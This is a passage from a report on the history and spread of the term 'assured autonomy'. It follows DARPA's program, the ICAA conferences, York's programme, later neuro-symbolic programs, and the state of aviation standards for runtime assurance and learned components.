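In 2022, three-quarters of the conference's papers came from Johns Hopkins or Vanderbilt. The next year, most of the papers, 14 in all, came from elsewhere. Four of these had authors at the University of Pennsylvania, HRL or Northrop Grumman, all of which had been on DARPA's evaluation teams. Sources of the other ten included NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Northeastern University and the Army. In 2024, ten papers came from outside the two universities, and none had an author at an organization that had been on those teams. One, however, was by Radoslav Ivanov, who had worked on Verisig at Penn and had since moved to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute.

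So the conference attracted people whom DARPA's program was probably not paying. Some had also attended the 2019 workshop, including Howard Shrobe of MIT, who co-chaired the first conference, and Missy Cummings and Laura Humphrey, who published papers at the second. Their participation in the conferences is better evidence of a community than their attendance at the workshop, because they came back when nobody was preparing a report for federal agencies.

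Half of the 18 papers in 2024 were short reports on work in progress, and six of the nine full-session papers had authors from Johns Hopkins or Vanderbilt. The conference stayed mostly American despite its title. In 2022 it had papers from Thales in Britain and from German universities, but in 2023 and 2024 every paper's first author worked in the United States.

Of the 56 papers in the three proceedings, only one, from Northrop Grumman, has "assured autonomy" in its title. DARPA's adjective "learning-enabled" appears in three titles, one in each year. The titles suggest that researchers who published at the conference had little need for its name when describing their own work.

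Their problems also had less in common than those of DARPA's teams. Some papers fit the program's package well. In 2023 the company Weather Gage Technologies presented a "watchdog" that checks whether an unmanned ship obeys COLREGS, the collision rules in Neema's 2017 example, and a Johns Hopkins group presented a fallback controller for avoiding collisions. But the proceedings also include papers on fooling spam filters, bias in chatbots, a parking system that uses a blockchain, booby traps for hackers who target space systems, and translating computer code from C++ to Rust. No single benchmark could measure progress across all of these topics.

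The organizers gradually moved the conference toward DARPA's set of topics. ICAA's 2023 call for papers concentrated on detecting and recovering from violations of safety, security and privacy. The 2024 call put design first and added formally verified autonomy, runtime assurance, and systems that learn in the field. It also added neuro-symbolic learning (the subject of DARPA's next program) and the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The 2024 program chair came from Vanderbilt, which may explain the emphasis on DARPA's topics.

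The conference seems not to have been held in 2025 or 2026. The first three were 14 and 16 months apart, and by October 2026 two years had passed since the last one. The second test for a field is whether it has recurring venues, and this series is weak evidence of that, although Johns Hopkins might still revive it. Money may be part of the reason for the gap. The Johns Hopkins institute sponsored the 2022 and 2024 conferences, so the series depended heavily on one university's budget.

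EasyChair's *WAAM2022* describes a 2022 workshop in Charlotte that also used the name, presenting "assured autonomy" as a new term for questions about whether AI systems work as intended. In their welcome, published by the IEEE Computer Society, the organizers called it the first annual workshop and added "we hope". In 2024, researchers at universities in Sweden and Denmark organized a conference track in Crete. *Verification and Learning for Assured Autonomy*, by Pardo Jimenez, Dubhashi and colleagues, describes the track as bringing together people from formal methods, control and AI. This use of the term is much closer to DARPA's than the NSF grant's is.

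### Vanderbilt, Neema and the website

Vanderbilt researchers submitted papers to the conference and also helped run it. CPS-VO lists Gabor Karsai, one of the leaders of Vanderbilt's project for DARPA, as chair of the 2023 conference. Three colleagues, Abhishek Dubey, James Weimer and Yogesh Barve, handled the program, finances and publicity. Weimer had co-authored Verisig while at Penn. The conference moved to Nashville in 2024, only two months after Vanderbilt's contract under the program ended. The university therefore cannot count as an independent adopter of the name, at least for those years.

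Neema also went to Vanderbilt, where he became a professor in August 2020, more than two years after the university won its contract. This is not unusual, since DARPA's managers serve limited terms and often move to or from universities. But because he was the program's first manager, his publishing at a conference organized largely by one of its contractors doesn't show the name reaching a new user. His 2023 paper there, written with Susmit Jha of SRI International and others, was about using formal methods to reduce false statements by large language models, so even his work at the conference had moved beyond vehicles.

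By 2024 Vanderbilt was using a looser definition than DARPA's. *ICAA 2024 hosted by VU-ISIS*, a report from the conference's host, Vanderbilt's Institute for Software Integrated Systems, defines assured autonomy as the ability to ensure that AI and autonomous machines are safe, secure and reliable. The definition doesn't mention evidence, learning or updates in operation.

DARPA had promised publicly available tools, and the program's website for them, the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, still had the subtitle "Continual Assurance of Learning-Enabled, Cyber-Physical Systems" in June 2026. The site also carried announcements for the conference, some of them posted by Barve. The newest was the call for papers for October 2024. Researchers can keep using the software even if nobody updates the site, but a portal with no news for almost two years does little to bring a field together.

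### York, without DARPA's money

The University of York, in England, began its Assuring Autonomy International Programme in 2018, the same year as DARPA's contracts. Its name and aims were similar to those of DARPA's program, but its money came from Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. The foundation also funds the programme's successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy.

York had its own reasons to work on this, because its engineers had been developing ways to draw and check safety cases since the 1990s and machines that learn were an obvious next problem. One result was AMLAS, a method for building the safety case for a learned component. It sets out what evidence each stage of development should contribute, from safety requirements through training data, training and testing to deployment. For the automatic brake, the developer would have to justify both the network's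 test score and the choice of training images, including whether they contain enough fog.

The two approaches overlap, but York's method mainly helps people write and review a better argument before a machine goes into service, while Neema wanted software to re-evaluate the argument during the drive. An engineer could use both, with AMLAS supplying the evidence about the network and a monitor checking whether its conditions still hold.

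York's work makes it unlikely that research on assuring machines that learn depended on DARPA's program. It is less clear whether York's name came from DARPA, since people at York could have read about the program after DARPA announced it in August 2017. But "assuring autonomy" is a natural phrase for specialists in safety assurance who have begun to study autonomous machines, as "assured autonomy" was for NASA in 2013. York kept its name after DARPA's program was scheduled to end in 2022, because York's sponsor continued to pay for the work.

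## 2022–2026: the name and the work after the program

In June 2022, before its Assured Autonomy program had ended, DARPA issued a call for a new program, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022). The title kept "assured" but replaced "autonomy" with a kind of machine learning. In the call, DARPA also described what it thought the earlier program had achieved and what remained unsolved.

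### Why DARPA changed direction

DARPA credited Assured Autonomy with three results: tools that explore a machine's behavior by proof and simulation, monitors with ways to recover when a learned component goes wrong, and a framework for assurance cases. These match three of Neema's four technical areas, but the framework falls short of his plan. DARPA described structured arguments that engineers had found the major hazards and dealt with their causes. DARPA did not mention a computer re-evaluating those arguments during operation, which had been Neema's main addition to earlier ideas.

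Engineers had become faster at finding a network's defects, but their only remedy was to retrain the network, which might not remove the defect. With Boeing's taxiing system, extra training had even made one network worse.

The other problem was that backups took over too often. A drone that flies home whenever its monitor raises an alarm may be safe but rarely finish a mission. If the chance of an alarm is 2 percent in each minute of a one-hour flight, the chance of finishing is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30 percent. At 0.1 percent a minute, the drone would finish 94 percent of its flights. An engineer could lower the alarm rate by making the monitor less sensitive, but that would make the drone less safe. DARPA wanted learned components that needed the backup less often.

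It proposed to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which uses explicit rules, equations and logic that engineers already know how to check. DARPA suspected that networks fail partly because they treat each input as unrelated to the one before. Suppose a car is moving at 20 meters per second toward a parked truck, and its network estimates the gap ten times a second as 50, 48, 61 and 44 meters. A network that processes each image separately does not compare the 61 with earlier readings. But the car covers 2 meters between images, so the third reading should be about 46, and no truck could pull away fast enough to widen the gap by 13 meters in a tenth of a second. A simple equation can catch this error, and engineers can verify the equation. The equation would not help if the network overestimated every gap by 10 meters, because the readings would still fall by 2 meters each time.

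DARPA wanted to build symbolic reasoning into a network's training, not just use rules to check its output. In the proposed training, the network adjusts to the data, then a program searches for an equation or a short piece of code that reproduces the same data, and the two steps alternate until the symbolic part stops changing. DARPA cited two recent results as grounds for confidence. In one, a hybrid system learned to control a machine with a small program that people could read and verify, and it avoided crashes in environments it had not encountered in training. In the other, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of where objects were, and in several cases accuracy was 30 to 40 percent above the baseline.

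Three years later, the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) was more cautious. It said that hybrids could make systems easier to explain, but found that they do well mainly in simulation and have trouble with new tasks.

The new program still involved autonomy, though DARPA had dropped the word from the title. DARPA planned to demonstrate the hybrids on an autonomous machine that would survey a crowded city unaided and build a picture of what was happening there. The machine would also carry an "effects payload", a military term that usually means a weapon or a jammer, under human supervision. The call also made evaluation a separate technical area with a single award, perhaps because applicants to the first program, Neema's, had each proposed their own measures.

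DARPA's later program CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) moved further from the name "assured autonomy." DARPA wants "high-assurance" AI that combines machine learning with automated reasoning, and responses were due by April 10, 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. Teams must work out what such combinations can guarantee, keep the computing manageable as problems grow, and release open-source software. The notice does not mention vehicles, but DARPA gives the familiar reason that machine learning alone is hard to explain and verify, and that the military is slow to adopt systems it cannot trust.

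People outside DARPA have started asking for money under the newer label, "neuro-symbolic". New Lines Institute's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* calls on federal agencies to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in "safety-critical neuro-symbolic AI". That is $300 million a year, about 15 times what DARPA's Assured Autonomy program spent. The institute wants NITRD, the federal body whose groups had asked for the assured autonomy workshops, to help direct the effort. This is only a proposal, but a research group that hoped to benefit would have more reason to write "neuro-symbolic" than "assured autonomy" in its next application.

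### What people call the work now

The phrase is still used mostly by institutions that had already adopted it. Johns Hopkins still had its institute in late 2025 and its scholarship project in mid-2026, and both use "assured autonomy" more broadly than DARPA did. In its 2019 plan, NASA kept the name for its aviation thrust but gave it a plainer goal, to "safely implement autonomy in aviation applications". NASA said then that it updates the plan every two years, so the 2019 edition is poor evidence of what the agency calls this work in 2026.

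New events tend to use other names. The closest is *Interactive Co-Design of Safe and Assured Autonomous Systems*, a CPS-IoT Week workshop held in Saint-Malo, France, in May 2026, with a contact address at Berkeley. Its subject is how to find out what people want from a machine and write it down precisely enough to check, a step that comes before Neema's tree of claims. The organizers suggested that large language models could turn speech, diagrams and demonstrations into formal requirements. The military's working group had raised the same problem of unwritten requirements in 2014 with its example of a milk-fetching robot.

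That group called its subject the verification of autonomous systems, and roboticists still do. In *AI and the verification of autonomous systems*, Leahy, Olszewska and colleagues (2026) proposed a workshop for a major robotics conference in Pittsburgh that autumn. It would cover how to verify robots whose plans come from language models, and when to leave AI out because the robot would be easier to verify without it. In 2022 DARPA had called industry's drive toward ever-larger models unsustainable and unsuited to military machines with little data or computing power. Roboticists adopted the large models anyway and now have to work out how to verify them.

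"AI assurance" is probably the strongest rival name, but it is no more precise. SoS-VO's *Assurance and Security for AI-enabled Systems 2026*, a notice for an April conference in Maryland, lists safety, security, equity, reliability, interpretability, robustness and privacy under the term. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) uses it more narrowly. Its paper for a meeting of aviation authorities defined AI assurance as evidence that a system does its intended job safely and reliably within its declared operating conditions. This definition is close to DARPA's sense of assured autonomy and would not cover a chatbot that treats its users unfairly.

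At Berkeley, "Verified AI" means AI with strong, ideally provable, assurances that it meets formally specified requirements, according to the talk abstract listed by Netys. The VerifAI toolkit belonged both to this older research agenda and to DARPA's program, so someone who searched for only one of the names would miss part of its history.

This report gives dated examples but has no reliable yearly count of papers that use "assured autonomy", so it is unclear whether researchers use the term more or less than they did before 2017 or in 2022. A search that includes venue names would inflate such a count, since it would match all 56 papers from the three conferences, although only one has the phrase in its title. A count should also allow for growth in the whole subject. If papers with the phrase rose from 20 to 40 a year while papers on the safety of machine learning rose from 500 to 5,000,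 use of the phrase would have doubled, but its share would have fallen from 4 percent to 0.8 percent. Somebody would also have to read the papers, because the term has been used for work on a spam filter, a drone's radio link and a neural network that steers a car.

### How much of the package reached aviation

Aviation is a good test of whether the research outlasted the program, because aviation regulators approve designs against written standards and DARPA had tried its methods on a Boeing aircraft.

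Runtime assurance has advanced furthest. GlobalSpec, which catalogs technical standards, dates the first edition of ASTM F3269 to September 1, 2017, 16 days after DARPA announced its program, so the standard cannot be a result of the program. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), expands the scope from the flight behavior of unmanned aircraft to aircraft systems in general. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. Its worked examples include a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network that adapts while it controls an unmanned aircraft.

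ASTM gives practical reasons for using the method. A manufacturer could install a car-industry component whose source code only the supplier has seen, because the safety argument does not depend on that component. Engineers could also improve the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. In the autopilot example, ASTM separates assured data from unassured data, which is the right distinction when a camera might give the monitor wrong data. The standard can only require trustworthy data, so the engineer still has to find a sensor that supplies it.

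Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues described the thinking behind the second edition. They worked at the Technical University of Munich, a small company called Nodein Autonomy, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the German Aerospace Center and Boeing. Only Boeing appears on DARPA's lists of teams, so DARPA's program may have influenced the revision through Boeing, but the program is hard to call the source. The 2017 edition certainly influenced the program, since Collins Aerospace, in its work for DARPA, had designed its monitoring architecture to follow that edition.

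Evidence about the learned component itself has taken longer. In 2019 SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the United States and Europe, formed a joint committee on AI. In slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee said a draft of its main standard, which carries both numbers, had drawn about 1,800 comments in its first ballot. It planned to publish the standard in June 2026. In October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a new target of December 31.

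The committee limited the first version to models trained on labeled examples and then frozen. Aviation engineers grade functions from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety, and the draft covers nothing more critical than level C. Of the two learned parts in Neema's automatic brake, the vision network might qualify if the hazard were low enough, but the adaptive controller would not. A second version is to cover more kinds of learning.

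The committee also wrote in the slides that a model, once in service, is software and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. DARPA's teams would probably have resisted this. Neema had wanted confidence to fall in fog and recover when the car slowed. The two views can be reconciled, since an engineer could qualify a model only for clear weather and have a separate monitor decide when the weather is clear. That would preserve conditional evidence, though nobody would recalculate the safety argument in flight.

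The aviation regulators are still developing their own guidance. EASA wants authorities to ask how a company will detect data drift, declining performance and unexpected behavior after a system goes into service, which is similar to DARPA's continual assurance. EASA published its detailed specifications in November 2025 and the third version of its guidance in June 2026, both as proposals. It wrote the specifications in response to the European Union's AI Act, not to DARPA's work.

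In the United States, the FAA's work dates to 2022, when an advisory committee recommended that the agency start on AI assurance, according to Pham (2024) in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*. Pham says the spread of AI in aviation had made the problem urgent. In the resulting roadmap, the FAA acknowledges that aviation lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*. The agency therefore probably did not regard DARPA's package as a finished method. On September 28, 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft certification policy on any subject, though one on AI may be in preparation.

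Research for the regulators continues. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, assesses runtime assurance among other methods and recommends new standards and certification processes for AI. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), from the FAA's technical center, builds a structured argument for a learned system at level A, the most critical level. The SAE committee does not yet accept learned systems at that level, and the paper carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

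| Part of DARPA's package | Where aviation stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Runtime assurance | A standard since 2017, revised in 2021 |
| Design-time evidence for learned components | A draft standard, for frozen models up to level C |
| Monitoring after approval | Part of EASA's proposed approach |
| A structured safety argument for a learned component | Research, up to level A, but not FAA policy |
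| A safety argument that a computer re-evaluates in operation | No equivalent in the SAE committee's slides or EASA's paper |

Practice is most advanced in the first row, which owes the least to the program. The last row, the part most distinctively Neema's, has made the least visible progress. Regulators have an understandable reason to hesitate, because a pilot or an inspector can read a fixed argument and object to it, but if the argument changes several times a minute, they have to trust the software that changes it.

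### What the National Academies heard and wrote

Neema briefed the committee that wrote *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* for 40 minutes in March 2023, according to an agenda from the National Academies (2023). Open Philanthropy, a private foundation, paid for the study, according to the report's front matter, so the work had another independent sponsor by then, if only for one report. The committee considered only physical harm from machines such as cars, medical robots and power grids, a scope closer to DARPA's than to the broad definition Topcu and colleagues chose in 2020.

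To show the size of the problem, the National Academies compared the error rate of the best vision networks, about 3 in 100 images on a standard test, with the one-in-a-billion rate that safety engineers often require. The second rate is 30 million times lower. The comparison is rough, because engineers usually state their rate per hour of operation and a single misclassified image need not cause an accident. Still, no amount of ordinary training seems likely to close a gap that large.

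The committee therefore wants engineers to build safe systems from components known to make mistakes, for example by adding radar to a camera. Suppose the camera misses 3 obstacles in 100 and the radar misses 1 in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss 3 obstacles in 100,000. That rate is a thousand times better than the camera's alone but still 30,000 times worse than one in a billion. If heavy rain affects both sensors, the gain is smaller.

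Much of the committee's research agenda would have fitted into DARPA's 2017 call. The committee wanted networks that report how uncertain they are, ways to detect inputs outside a network's competence, and verification methods that work on larger systems. It also wanted an "outer loop", in which a machine detects something new, reacts safely, and passes the data to engineers who retrain it. The National Academies acknowledged progress in verifying "neural networks or learning enabled systems" (the second term is DARPA's), but treated the main problems of the Assured Autonomy program as open.

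The National Academies committee's most important finding was that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have "minimal interaction" and different methods, standards and cultures. The committee called for a new engineering discipline to bring the two groups together, which suggests that assured autonomy had not already become that discipline.

The committee was also promoting the name "embodied AI". It proposed a national effort under that name, modeled on the cyber-physical systems initiative of the early 2000s, which NITRD had urged and which NSF, DARPA and other agencies turned into programs. The term "cyber-physical systems" also began as sponsors' language, and many researchers still use it for their own work long after the first grants. Like Topcu and colleagues, who claimed that there was no national program, the committee was asking for a new effort and so had some incentive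 to understate what existed. But it had heard about DARPA's program from the program's first manager, so it can't have overlooked it.

### Three explanations for the spread

DARPA's own explanation for what happened is that it established a community of researchers and practitioners in AI safety. It makes this claim in *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, an undated briefing written while the program was still developing its tools, and cites as evidence workshops, a neural network verification competition, the CPS-VO website, publications and international collaborations. Building a community is a legitimate aim for the agency. In CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, a transcript of a Washington think tank event, a DARPA speaker says one possible reason to invest is to help a research community form.

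The second explanation is that self-driving cars and neural networks worried many people at about the same time, and DARPA's program was one response among several. The third is that existing groups used the wording of DARPA's call to describe work they were already doing. All three can be partly true, but they predict different things.

If DARPA created a community, people who had not worked together before should have started to, and should have continued after the money ended. There is some evidence that they started. Vanderbilt and Penn researchers compared their verification tools, and the rules required monitoring teams to use other teams' vehicles. The items on DARPA's list are weaker evidence. The verification competition could probably have started without DARPA's awards, the CPS-VO website already existed when it carried the notice of Neema's briefing in 2017, and the conference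 that some of the teams attended seems to have stopped in 2024. The "minimal interaction" the National Academies described between two professions also counts against DARPA's claim, though a small community could exist between them even if that description is right about the professions as a whole.

Organizations that DARPA did not fund began similar work around the same years, each under its own name, as would be expected if a wave of concern was responsible. York's program started in 2018, the SAE and EUROCAE committee in 2019, and the FAA's work on AI assurance in 2022. Pham explicitly attributes the FAA's work to the spread of AI. A wave of concern explains the research well, but not why people chose the words "assured autonomy" or "learning-enabled", since most of these organizations chose others.

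If researchers had only relabeled their work, the same people would have been working on the same problems before and after 2017, with new words in their titles. Verification of autonomous machines was not new. Redfield (2019) sorted the 26 challenges that her working group had identified in 2014 into abstraction, models, tests and tools, with deep learning as one of the later complications. The short deadline for DARPA's call also favored existing work, and Vanderbilt used DARPA's adjective in its project's name. But ReSonAte, software that recalculated a car's collision risk as its cameras failed, was new work on a problem that Neema had posed, and the Berkeley group kept its own name.

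Better evidence would come from comparing groups that DARPA funded with similar groups that it did not. Suppose that between 2016 and 2021 the funded groups went from 10 papers a year on assuring learned components to 30, and the unfunded groups from 10 to 25. General growth in the field would then account for about 15 of the 20 extra papers, and DARPA's money for about 5. Even 5 would probably be an overestimate, because DARPA chose groups that it expected to do well. To see whether the program created a lasting research community, one could also list pairs of authors who first wrote together during the program, one from machine learning and one from safety engineering, and count how many still did so after the last contracts ended in 2024.

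Without those figures, the wave seems the better explanation for the research, judging by the dates, because so much of it began without DARPA's money and continued after the money moved elsewhere. Relabeling explains much of the vocabulary, especially among the contractors. DARPA's claim to have created the community looks too strong, but the program paid for tools that people still use and made specialists in proof, monitoring and safety arguments try to combine their work.
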